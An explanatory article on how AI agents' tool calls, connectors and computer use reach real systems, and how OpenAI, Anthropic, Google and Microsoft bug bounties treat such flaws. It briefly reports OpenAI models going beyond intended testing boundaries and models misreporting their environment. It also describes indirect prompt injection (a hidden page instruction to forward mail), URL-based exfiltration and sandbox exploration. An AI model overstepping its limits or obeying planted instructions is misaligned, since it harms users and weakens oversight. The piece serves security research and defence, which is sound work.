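# AI agents that use tools and computers: how far their actions reach, and what bug bounty programmes count as a vulnerability

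## How a model's text becomes an action, and how bug bounties work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. The action can be a web search, an edit to a file, an email or a click on a screen. Earlier chatbots only produced text, so a person had to carry out anything they recommended. Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that when a model has no tools, "you become its hands". Agents free the user from that job, but they also remove the incidental safeguard of a person reading the text before anything happens.

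A manipulated agent can therefore do damage outside the chat window, and the companies that sell agents have had to find ways to learn about such cases early. One way is the bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting vulnerabilities under published rules. Bug bounties predate agents and were developed for ordinary software, where a vulnerability is usually a mistake in code that somebody can fix. It is harder to decide whether a model following the wrong person's instructions counts as a vulnerability.

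A user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page, such as a hotel's cancellation terms. The assistant also has access to the user's mail, because the user connected it a month ago for another purpose and has not thought about it since.

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies its arguments. This list goes into the model's input with the user's request. The model can then output a tool call, which is structured text that ordinary software turns into an action.

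In the hotel case, the model first outputs a tool call that names a page-fetching tool and gives the page's address as its argument, then stops. A program reads the call, contacts the hotel's web server, downloads the page, adds its text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cancellation terms are now in the model's context, the text it receives as input on each turn, so it can write the summary. If it needs a second page, it outputs another call and the program repeats these steps. In code this is a "while" loop that runs as long as the model's output ends in a tool call.

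The program that carries out a model's tool call runs either in the developer's application or on Anthropic's servers. The application handles the developer's own tools, along with shell commands, file edits and desktop control, although Anthropic publishes the schemas for those three. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its servers, and the model may do several searches before the developer's application receives anything. So the first machine a bad call reaches may belong to Anthropic, the developer or the user.

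An agent can fetch a public page without a login, but it needs one to read mail. A connector gives the agent access to another service under the user's login. The tools on Anthropic's *Gmail* connector page include search_threads, get_thread, forward and send_message. The user turns on such a connector through OAuth, a standard procedure that lets one service access a user's account at another without receiving the password. The user signs in at Google and approves a list of permissions, and the assistant's software receives a token, a string that it sends with each later request.

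The token stays with the program. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes the same arrangement for ChatGPT. The company keeps credentials out of the model's input so that an attacker who manipulates the model has little chance of extracting them. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not stop an attacker from misusing the token through the model. An attacker who wants a message from the mailbox does not need the token if they can get the model to output "forward this message", because the program will attach the token itself.

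The program can check the call before running it. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes an approval prompt that appears by default for sending, replying and forwarding, although the owners of company plans decide whether members may let these actions run without one. ChatGPT lets users choose which actions need approval. Under "Always ask", the app requests permission even before it reads anything. Under "Allow read actions", it requests permission only before making changes, and under "Allow low-risk actions", minor changes are approved automatically. Some accounts can also choose "Allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk.

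Many connectors now share a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. In the version of 28 July 2026, a call is a short web request. The sample in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes has the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and the query "otters". The method and tool name also travel in the request's header, where a company's gateway can read them and block a call without opening the rest. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise within the year. (Automated builds download such kits too, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users.)

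MCP standardises the message that calls a tool, while the application determines whether anyone is asked before it is sent. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires explicit user consent and warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", but it leaves the consent screens to developers. The 2026 version makes their work easier by letting a server answer a call with a request for more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The application then repeats the call with the answer attached.

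### One step of computer use

Many services have no connector. A model can still operate them through computer use, in which it sees the screen through screenshots and simulates mouse and keyboard input. For example, an assistant without a Gmail connector could still reach the user's email through a browser where the user is already signed in to webmail.

The program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, such as a left click at position 512, 742, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The program moves the pointer there, clicks, and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to produce the next action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes this cycle, and Google has developers build the same one for its own model.

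In OpenAI's equivalent loop, a call can have the status "completed" before anything has happened on the screen, because the status means only that the model has finished writing the call. The program should check the call before carrying it out. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, where the task is to open a panel on a parcel-pickup page, the only actions allowed are screenshots and left clicks inside the rectangle of that one control. The program checks the position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved.

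Methods that make an agent more efficient also make its actions harder to check. Claude can return several actions in a batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action rather than once per turn. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Astra, recommending that the model write a short script to operate the interface, with loops and conditions if needed. The check then has to cover a whole program, so a rule about where the pointer may go is no longer enough.

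An OAuth token limits an agent to a list of permissions, but an agent using a signed-in browser can do whatever the user could do there, including changing mail settings or using a bank site open in another tab. Anthropic warns that working inside applications that require a login raises the risk of a bad outcome, and both companies tell developers to run computer use in an isolated environment, or sandbox.

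### Instructions and data in one stream

When the program added the hotel's page to the conversation, the model received a single sequence of text containing the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's own tool call and then the page. Labels separate these parts. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool result is sent in a message with the role "user", the same role used for what the person types, and a tag identifies it as a tool result. But the labels are also part of the input. The model has learned to take account of them, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

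Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written site passes them to its database, which executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that language models have no equivalent way to separate commands from data, because they only process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. He thinks it very possible that developers will never fully solve this problem.

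An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) supports his point that labels are weak. The researchers wrapped whole conversations in the tags that mark tool output and measured which role the text had in the models' internal representations. Despite the tags, text in an assistant's style still registered as the assistant's at 85 to 98%. Text in a user's style also kept registering as the user's, though less strongly. The experiment measured internal states, not successful attacks, but it offers a reason why a sentence on a web page that reads like a user's request can have the effect of one.

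Vendors train their models to resist prompt injection, and the training helps. Anthropic also runs classifiers, smaller models that scan the results of computer use, including screenshots. When a classifier flags a possible injection, the system steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Even with the classifiers running, Anthropic tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions. David C says attackers can endlessly rephrase their instructions to avoid filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

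### Indirect prompt injection, and how a jailbreak differs

Suppose someone has hidden instructions in the hotel's page, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant that reads it to find a certain kind of message in the user's mailbox and forward it to an outside address. The user sees only the cancellation terms, but the model also receives the hidden instructions and may output a call to search_threads and then a call to forward. The program runs the search with the user's token. If approval prompts are on, the user gets one chance to notice that summarising cancellation terms shouldn't involve forwarding mail. If they are off, the program forwards the message, even though no password has leaked and all the software has worked as its developers wrote it.

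In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker and not for the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) set out the idea and demonstrated attacks on live products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing. The attacker needs no access to the model, only to something the model is likely to retrieve. Before the paper, people had assumed that the attacker would be the one typing to the model.

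Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a component with privileges makes a privileged request on behalf of someone who has none. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, so designers should assume that an attacker who can inject text can do as much as one with direct access to the agent's tools. He also recommends an idea from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should drop to the privileges of any party whose text it processes. In the hotel example, the assistant would lose the mail tools as soon as it had read the page. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent a user from having the summary mailed to a travelling companion, and such requests are a large part of why people connect their mail.

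A jailbreak is a prompt that users write to make a model produce content its rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained about this in a March 2024 post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (listed on his weblog, Willison 2024). He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters in the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to someone else's untrusted text (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

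Willison's definition also covers a user who types something to override the developer's prompt, with no third person involved. The word "indirect" narrows it to cases like the hotel example, where the attacker and the user are different people. Bounty rules depend heavily on that difference. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they asked for, and any harm falls on the vendor's reputation or a later target, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. A hidden paragraph may use jailbreak tricks to get the model to comply, so the wording of an attack is a poor guide to which of the two it is.

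### What happens to a bug report

Suppose a security researcher discovers the hotel trick before a criminal does. She first checks the programme's scope, which defines the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about. If her finding is out of scope, the programme's other rules hardly matter.

Next she needs a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw works. She can't use the real hotel's page or a stranger's mailbox. In its public bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic forbids attacks that compromise other people's accounts and tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. So she puts a test page on her own site, connects her own mailbox containing a dummy message, and writes down each step that makes the message leave the mailbox. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks enough detail to reproduce the problem, and it reserves the right to close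 theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI.

A bug in ordinary software is usually called "reproducible" if the same input gives the same failure. But a model that reads a hidden paragraph telling it to forward a dummy message may obey on one run and ignore the paragraph on the next. OpenAI (2026) therefore requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time.

After someone submits a report, staff at the company, or at a platform that manages the programme, triage it. They check that it is in scope, try to reproduce the problem and pass the report to whoever is responsible for handling it. OpenAI has one programme for security and another for safety, and its teams may move a report between them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days.

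Then the company rates the severity, which is roughly how much harm the flaw could do and how easily. The rating depends heavily on the researcher's settings. If her dummy message left the mailbox while approval prompts were on, she has found a way round a boundary, meaning a limit meant to stop exactly this action. If she had switched the prompts off beforehand, the company can reply that she removed the boundary herself.

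Anthropic rewards only the first report of a flaw, provided that its staff can reproduce it. It pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That rule suits ordinary code, where the cause may be one faulty function. It would suit prompt injection poorly if read strictly, because a great many cases stem from the same property of language models. To tell two findings apart, the people doing triage presumably have to look for something more specific, like a missing approval prompt.

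Payment usually rises with the severity of the flaw. The last step is disclosure, or publishing the flaw, which researchers often care about most because their reputations depend on it. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else about the flaw until it gives written permission. In exchange, it offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anyone who makes threats or demands money as a condition of reporting loses this protection.

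### Bounties reach the AI companies

OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme on 11 April 2023 with Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others. OpenAI (2023) announced rewards of $200 to $20,000, depending on severity and impact. The models themselves were out of scope. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that problems with a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". By mid-June OpenAI had accepted 50 reports and paid an average of about $786 for each, or roughly $39,000 in total. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, expected the situation to change within a year, once other products had generative AI built in.

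In October 2023 Google published criteria for which AI flaws its existing reward programme would cover, and these depended on who was harmed. The programme covered an injection that the victim can't see and that changes the state of the victim's account, but not a jailbreak in the researcher's own session. The hotel page would probably have qualified, since it acts on somebody else's mailbox without their knowledge.

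In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden subjects. Its head of global affairs told Axios that many bounties at the time refused jailbreaks outright (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*). Anthropic did not open a public bounty until May 2026, when it closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to the new bounty (Anthropic, 2026). That bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks and direct them to a separate email address.

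OpenAI's safety bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, covers attacks in which a third party's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do harm. It accepts reports of serious risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". A researcher who builds a hotel page that hijacks an agent this way can therefore collect a reward without OpenAI having to call her finding a vulnerability.

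## What counts as reach beyond the chat

Infrastructure reach is the effect of a model's action on systems outside the conversation, whether or not anyone permitted it. In the hotel example, the user asked for a summary and the agent sent a message from the mailbox. The conversation is the text that the model receives and produces. Anything else that stores data or runs code is a system, such as a mailbox, a laptop or a rented server. Reading also counts as an effect, because an agent that has only read a file can repeat its contents elsewhere.

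No bounty programme uses "infrastructure reach" as an official category. In *Security on the path to AGI* (March 2025), OpenAI offers rewards for vulnerabilities "within our infrastructure and products", which leaves out a stranger's web server. Infrastructure reach includes that server, and also actions that nobody minds, such as an assistant sending an email exactly as its user dictated it.

### Four explanations for "Done"

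Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete an old invoice, and the assistant replies "Done, I've deleted it". The assistant could give this reply after any of four different events.

The model may have written the sentence without making a tool call. In that case the invoice is still there, and nothing reached beyond the chat. OpenAI's bug bounty rules (in a copy from July 2024) list this kind of output as out of scope, under hallucinations. One of the examples is "Getting the model to pretend to be a computer and execute code".

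Or the model may have run a script that deleted a copy of the invoice inside the container, the isolated Linux environment where ChatGPT runs code. This has some reach, since it deleted a file on a real server. But the code ran where OpenAI intended, and the user's original invoice is untouched.

An assistant with a connector to the user's file storage may have deleted the original invoice. The loss could be serious if it was the wrong one, but the user had approved the deletion, and the approval prompt and the storage service both worked as designed.

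The worst explanation is that the storage service failed to check who was making the request, so it let the assistant delete an invoice in a colleague's folder. That action crossed a boundary because the user has no right to open the folder.

An agent can cross a boundary even when the user has given permission. If a user approves a script and it then breaks out of its sandbox, the approval doesn't cover what happens next, because users can only permit what they are entitled to do themselves.

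### Three questions to ask of any case

A reader of a bug report can tell these cases apart by asking which system the action affected, whose authority it used, and which boundary should have stopped it.

In the hotel page example, the affected system is the user's mailbox. The authority is the user's, because the attacker had no rights in the mailbox and depended on the user's token. The boundary is the approval prompt, if the user left it on. If the user turned it off, only the model's training could have stopped the attack, and training doesn't count as a boundary here because no software enforces it.

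OpenAI sorts reports similarly. Its safety programme accepts reports of hijacked agents that do harm with tools they were allowed to use, and its security programme handles anything that gives users access "beyond authorized permissions". The safety rules cover agents that act on behalf of the user or read data as the user, with rewards of up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. DIGIT, a technology news site, lists "actions being carried out under someone else's account" among the harms in those rules.

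The answers to the three questions describe what happened, but they don't decide whether anybody pays a bounty. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors, reported a way out of the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Code that should have stayed isolated could run with the user's permissions, which is plainly a crossing by the test above. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour in April and a week later rejected the report as out of scope for its bounty.

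The third question is easiest to answer when the vendor has named its boundaries in advance, because a researcher who gets past one knows what she has broken. In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel invited hackers to attack the product in which its customers run agents' code. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes two targets, the boundary of the virtual machine and the network firewall outside it.

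### The five places an action can land

| Place | Example | Authority the action usually has | Boundary that should limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | A script runs in ChatGPT's container | The user's session, with few rights on the server | The sandbox wall |
| User's accounts | A connector forwards a message | The user's token | The token's permissions and the approval prompt |
| User's machine | A coding agent edits files on a laptop | The user's login on that laptop | A local sandbox and the approval prompt |
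| Build pipeline | An agent reviews a proposed code change | The pipeline's own credentials | Limits on those credentials and on who can trigger the agent |
| Outsiders' systems | An agent probes a stranger's web server | Often none that the owner has granted | The owner's access checks and the agent's network limits |

A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and publishes software when a developer changes the code. It has its own row because a bad change there can reach everyone who installs the software, most of whom have never used the agent.

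A product's name is a poor guide to where its actions take effect. ChatGPT Work, an agent for paying subscribers, has a cloud version and a desktop version. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises tests by Simon Willison, the desktop version can open files and run programs on the user's own machine. The cloud version runs code on a vendor's server with open internet access, so its actions may also affect servers that belong to others.

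An agent can also act in several places during one task. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended testing boundaries during security evaluations by two outside partners (OpenAI, 2026).

### OpenAI's sandbox rule and the uname check

The first question can be hard to answer from outside, as with ChatGPT's container. A user who gets the model to list system folders sees what looks like the inside of a company server. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is this a server leakage?*, a user was alarmed to find that ChatGPT could run system commands after describing its abilities as limited. Later in the thread, the user found the bounty rule that covers the case.

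That rule excludes code run inside the Python sandbox as "an intended product feature". A researcher who believes she has remote code execution outside the sandbox, the ability to run her own commands on a machine she shouldn't control, has to include the output of the command `uname -a` in her report. OpenAI also describes what the commands `whoami` and `ps` show inside the sandbox. Willison quoted the same wording in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* in November 2024 and found it "significantly more useful than their official documentation".

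The command uname -a prints a line about the operating system. In OpenAI's sample, the line shows that the machine runs Linux and gives its network name, its processor type, and the release number (4.4.0) and build date (10 January 2016) of its kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI tells researchers to look at the date in particular, since such an old kernel would be strange on a modern company's servers.

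The command whoami prints the name of the account running the commands, and in the sandbox it prints "sandbox". The command ps lists running programs and can show which account each belongs to. On an ordinary server, some programs would run under an administrator's account and others under several different accounts, but in the sandbox every program listed belongs to "sandbox".

The 2016 kernel doesn't exist. Its developers describe gVisor (2025) as an application kernel, a program that imitates Linux for the software inside it and keeps that software away from the host's real operating system. The source file gVisor's *version* (2026) contains the date as fixed text, and it matches the date in OpenAI's rules to the second. ChatGPT's sandbox therefore very likely ran on gVisor, and the line in the rules identifies the imitation kernel but doesn't show how old the underlying machine is.

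Others have made the same mistake about the date. In *Update kernel version reported by uname -r*, the developer thundergolfer (2024) asked gVisor's maintainers to raise the reported version after a user thought a service was running a very old kernel. One contributor explained that gVisor isn't Linux and that reporting a higher version would not change how it behaves.

### Why the output is evidence and not proof

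A researcher may paste uname output that a model made up without running the command. This output has a fixed format that appears in many manuals and forum posts, so a model asked to act as a Linux terminal can write a convincing line for any machine, including one with a modern kernel and an administrator's account.

This problem came up soon after OpenAI gave Code Interpreter to its first users. *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes about 20 hours of testing in which GPT-4 listed rules it was under and then broke them. For example, it denied being able to run system commands, then ran one that lists files. One commenter asked how the author knew that the commands had run. Others objected to treating GPT-4 as a source on its own instructions. The author, who had never seen those instructions directly, agreed that GPT-4 might have invented some of the constraints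 it listed, and expected that it had invented at least a third. So the model's account of its environment can understate or overstate what it can do there.

Logs from ordinary software are better evidence. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, points to the activity panel beside the chat, which shows the commands and their output. The model can write in its answer that it ran something, but it can't forge an entry in that panel. Willison also had ChatGPT download a file from a server that kept logs. The request came from an address in Microsoft's cloud in Iowa, which showed that a real machine had sent it and suggested where that machine was.

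Even genuine output can mislead. Anyone who controls an environment can replace the uname program with a short script that prints whatever they like. Some emulators, programs that imitate a whole computer, also have a setting that changes the kernel version they report. In *FATAL*, Santilli uses this setting to make the version match his other tools.

The sandbox can also change without anyone escaping from it. By May 2026 gVisor reported its release as 4.19.0-gvisor, with the old date still attached. A file listing that Willison published in January 2026 showed "root" and "oai" as the owners, so "sandbox" may no longer be the account name to look for. A researcher who compared her results with the 2024 sample might see both differences and mistake a newer sandbox for an escape.

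The check is therefore much better at ruling out escapes than at confirming them. If the output matches the sample, the report is almost certainly about the sandbox, because nobody who wants a reward would fake evidence against their own claim. If it doesn't match, OpenAI's staff still have to find out why. Under the rules, anyone reporting an escape must include the output, but there is no guarantee that an unfamiliar kernel will be enough to confirm one.

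A demonstration that staff can repeat, or a record on the vendor's side, would settle the question. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, OpenAI values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the impact. A pasted line of text does none of this. The company raised its rewards in November 2026 and added a bonus for high-quality reports.

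Reviewers can also make the opposite error and dismiss a real flaw as invention. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving text from ChatGPT during ordinary use that seemed to be another person's medical data. Reviewers first closed the report as not reproducible. After an internal review, OpenAI accepted that a flaw occurred "only in narrow conditions", fixed it, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000. It did not confirm that the data belonged to another user. Uzonyi argues that reviewers should check such reports against the company's own records before closing them, because a fluent invention and a real leak can look identical to the user. That seems right for leaks, and it applies equally to claimed escapes.

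### Marco Figueroa inside the container

Marco Figueroa, who writes for 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, began exploring the container in May 2024. He had asked ChatGPT to tidy some code and received an error about a missing directory, which made him wonder where the code was running. Figueroa (2024) recounts in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell* that a plain request to list the files gave him a view of the system. One folder had "openai_internal" in its name, and he spent hours reading through it.

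He then uploaded a small Python script that printed "Hello, World!", had ChatGPT run it, moved it to another folder and listed that folder to confirm the move. By then he felt as if he had full access to a machine. He checked OpenAI's bounty page, which offered rewards of up to $20,000, and found that his discovery was out of scope.

The three questions give the same result. The affected system was the container on OpenAI's servers. Figueroa acted on his own authority as a ChatGPT user, whose session included the right to run code. He never got outside the container, which was the boundary that mattered. Moving a file between folders shows that the code really ran and that the model didn't just make up the output, but the code ran where OpenAI meant it to run.

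The folder name is the best argument on the other side, because companies don't usually show customers things they label "internal". A commenter who had helped build the feature had already answered this in the discussion under *Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter*. The commenter wrote that the intended boundaries are "not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model", and that nothing in the container was private, including the code OpenAI used to operate the service. The commenter compared it to renting a virtual machine from Amazon, where customers expect to be able to look around.

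This design is sensible because a model can't reliably screen the code it runs. It is safer to assume that the user controls the whole container and to put the defences outside it. Security then depends entirely on those defences and on OpenAI keeping secrets out of the container.

The exclusion less clearly covers one of Figueroa's findings. When he shared a conversation, a second account could open the file he had stored in the container. He chose to share the conversation, so the second account arguably had his permission. But a user may think that sharing a chat shares only its text, and the permission is doubtful if they don't know that files are included. In a milder case from the 2023 post, a file saved in one conversation turned up in another conversation by the same user. The commenter from the development team called this surprising but said it had no security impact, since each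 user had a separate sandbox. Neither the user's permission nor separate sandboxes could explain a file turning up in a stranger's session when nobody had shared anything.

### Reading the sandbox's own configuration

By January 2026 the container could install software packages even though it couldn't make ordinary outbound connections. Willison asked ChatGPT to explore its environment and explain how this worked. Its report listed environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Several held the address of an internal OpenAI gateway that supplied the packages, along with the username "reader" and a password, which is starred out in his post.

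On the first two questions, a password on a company's internal system is no different from Figueroa's case, even though it sounds like a leak. The system is the container, and the authority is the user's own session. The container needs the password to fetch packages, and the labels on the settings suggest that it gives access only to copies of public packages, which anybody can download anyway.

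The answer would change if the password worked from outside the container or also opened a store of OpenAI's private code. The affected system would then be the gateway or the store, and the failed boundary would be the limit on what "reader" may read. A researcher may have to report the password without knowing how much it opens, because OpenAI forbids access to its confidential data and requires anyone who comes across such data to stop testing and report at once.

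The boundaries also change over time and differ between products, so the same connection can be an escape in one product and a feature in another. By August 2026, according to news.baeke.info, the ordinary chat container no longer installed packages, while ChatGPT Work could install them and connect freely to outside servers.

### A permitted tool with a use nobody intended

ChatGPT also had a tool that downloaded a file from a web address into the container. Willison considered whether an attacker could use it to steal data. A web address can carry extra text at its end, which the server can record when it receives the request. A hidden instruction could therefore tell the model to add private data to an address on the attacker's server and "download" a file from it, and the request would send the data to the attacker.

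Willison tried to build such an address, but the tool rejected it because, according to the error message, it had not appeared earlier in the conversation. He thought this was a deliberate safeguard against exfiltration. It is a full boundary because software enforces it regardless of what the model has been manipulated into trying.

Without that safeguard, the data would land on an outsider's server, under the user's authority, through a tool the vendor had supplied for downloading files. No boundary would have failed, because nobody had built one. The third question is therefore which boundary *should* have stopped the action. Nothing should have stopped Figueroa's script, since the container exists to run scripts. But a download tool that can carry private data to a stranger should check the address, and the lack of that check is a flaw engineers can fix.

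It is harder to say how strict the check should be. A separate tool for opening web pages let Willison open an address containing a short piece of constructed text, but a filter blocked a longer piece containing his earlier prompts. Some constructed addresses are legitimate, since many sites put search terms in the address, but a filter that allows short text could also let through a six-digit login code.

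## What the programmes accept and exclude

All the large programmes pay for ordinary flaws in the vendor's own software, and most refuse ordinary jailbreaks. They differ over attacks in which a stranger uses text to take over an agent, which then misuses access that its user gave it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each accept reports of these attacks under a different heading. Anthropic's public rules don't mention them.

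Any statement about scope needs a date, because the rules change often. The revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* has sixteen entries after the launch in October 2023, including one that added new kinds of flaw and another that removed an existing kind.

### OpenAI's security and safety programmes

OpenAI's security programme covers the company's services, and it covers problems with the model only when they affect one of those services. Its rules in July 2024 excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". A researcher therefore earned nothing for getting ChatGPT to write malicious code, but getting it to return another customer's records would presumably have qualified, because the service would have failed to protect them.

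OpenAI takes reports of problems with the model, including hallucinations, through a feedback form and does not pay for them. However, it may reward academic research on model safety and on the disclosure of training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "in some very limited cases".

Pogorelec's account of the November 2026 increase in security rewards lists ChatGPT, Codex and the platform developers use to access the models as core products. It also describes short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features, but mentions no change in scope.

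Besides the hijacked agents already described, OpenAI's safety programme of March 2026 covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. It also covers any other potentially harmful action by an agent, provided that the harm is plausible and material. This last category is probably the only part of either programme that could cover an OpenAI agent attacking a stranger's server.

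The safety programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and ways to bypass the controls that detect bots or enforce bans. According to SecurityWeek, the products in the programme's rules include the Atlas browser, Codex, the browsing agent Operator, and connectors. A flaw in a connector or an MCP integration counts if someone could abuse it to cause material harm. Researchers who test MCP must follow the terms of service of any outside company involved.

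Staff decide which programme handles a report "depending on scope and ownership", and the only firm rule concerns permissions. Under that rule, a report goes to the safety programme if a web page makes an agent mail out its user's own files, and to the security programme if the page makes the agent open another customer's files.

Some attacks would do both, for instance by hijacking an agent and then using it to exploit a connector with a missing access check. OpenAI's announcement has no rule for classifying reports of such attacks. How a report is classified matters to researchers because the top security rewards are more than ten times the top safety reward.

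### Anthropic's "infrastructure and code"

Anthropic also runs two programmes, but they differ more from each other. The public one is for vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code", according to rules dated 7 May 2026. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It also excludes phishing and other social engineering, denial of service, and dependency hijacking, in which an attacker gets a build to fetch a malicious package instead of the real one.

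These rules still apply to agents where ordinary software is supposed to restrict what they do. Anthropic discusses ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and flaws in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code. It treats reports about features released as betas or research previews as "non-core" for the first month. Agent features often start out as betas or previews, so researchers may have the most to find during that month.

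Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads only to a new warning in its documentation. The sum is small, but it covers an outcome that seems likely with agents, where a vendor accepts that a risk is real and leaves the software unchanged. In its rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of its assistant for work accounts, Microsoft instead excluded flaws that it could address by updating the documentation alone.

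Anthropic's other programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, does pay for model behaviour. The May 2026 version covers only universal jailbreaks that get past Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters against dangerous requests and answers, and that draw out detailed information about biological threats. Researchers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then receive free access to a test model and a set of harmful questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy. It directs reports of technical flaws, such as SQL injection, to a separate channel.

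A hijacked agent that leaks its user's email fits neither programme well, because the leak has nothing to do with biology and may not involve a mistake in Anthropic's code.

### Google's eight categories

Google began paying for reports of AI flaws through its abuse programme in 2023, then launched a separate programme for them in October 2025. The staff who announced it admitted that the scope of the AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a flaw belongs in the new programme only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of the problem. A Gmail bug that would exist without any AI has to be reported elsewhere.

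Google's programme has eight categories, numbered S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, since Google merged its reward tables for the two. The most serious category, S1, covers rogue actions, meaning attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the other seven. One covers leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and another covers lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which would presumably include planting a false memory in an assistant. The rest cover phishing through Google's own sites, model theft, access control bypass that lets an attacker take data, unauthorised use of server features, and persistent denial of service.

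Google also sorts its products into three tiers, which affect the reward. The flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. The third tier covers most other AI features in Google products.

Google excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems (cases where a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its makers intended) because it does not think a reward programme is the right format for "content-related issues". But its examples of qualifying bugs include prompt injections. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's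 account.

The two statements are compatible if the exclusion covers only injections that do no more than change what the model writes. Google's 2023 criteria drew roughly that line, separating hidden attacks on a victim's account from jailbreaks in a user's own session. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* kept that distinction and also covered injections into a tool whose answers led to decisions directly affecting the victim. The new programme's exclusion is very likely meant in the same way, but a researcher who saw only the exclusion could easily decide not to report a serious hijack.

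### Microsoft's test of who is harmed

Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules, last revised on 20 October 2026, exclude prompt injections with no security impact on "users other than the attacker". This implies that an injection that harms another user can qualify.

The bounty covers Copilot on the web, in phone apps, in Windows, on WhatsApp and Telegram, and in the Edge browser, including its AI browsing feature, Copilot Mode. Researchers have to use a personal account. A separate Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty covered work and school accounts in Outlook, Teams, Word and several other applications, but Microsoft opened it only to participants in a hacking event, and only from 17 February to 18 March 2026. A company's mailboxes are probably a more attractive target than most personal ones, so it is strange that the Copilot bounty excludes work accounts. Microsoft says that reports outside the scope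 of one bounty may still earn an award under its standard award policy.

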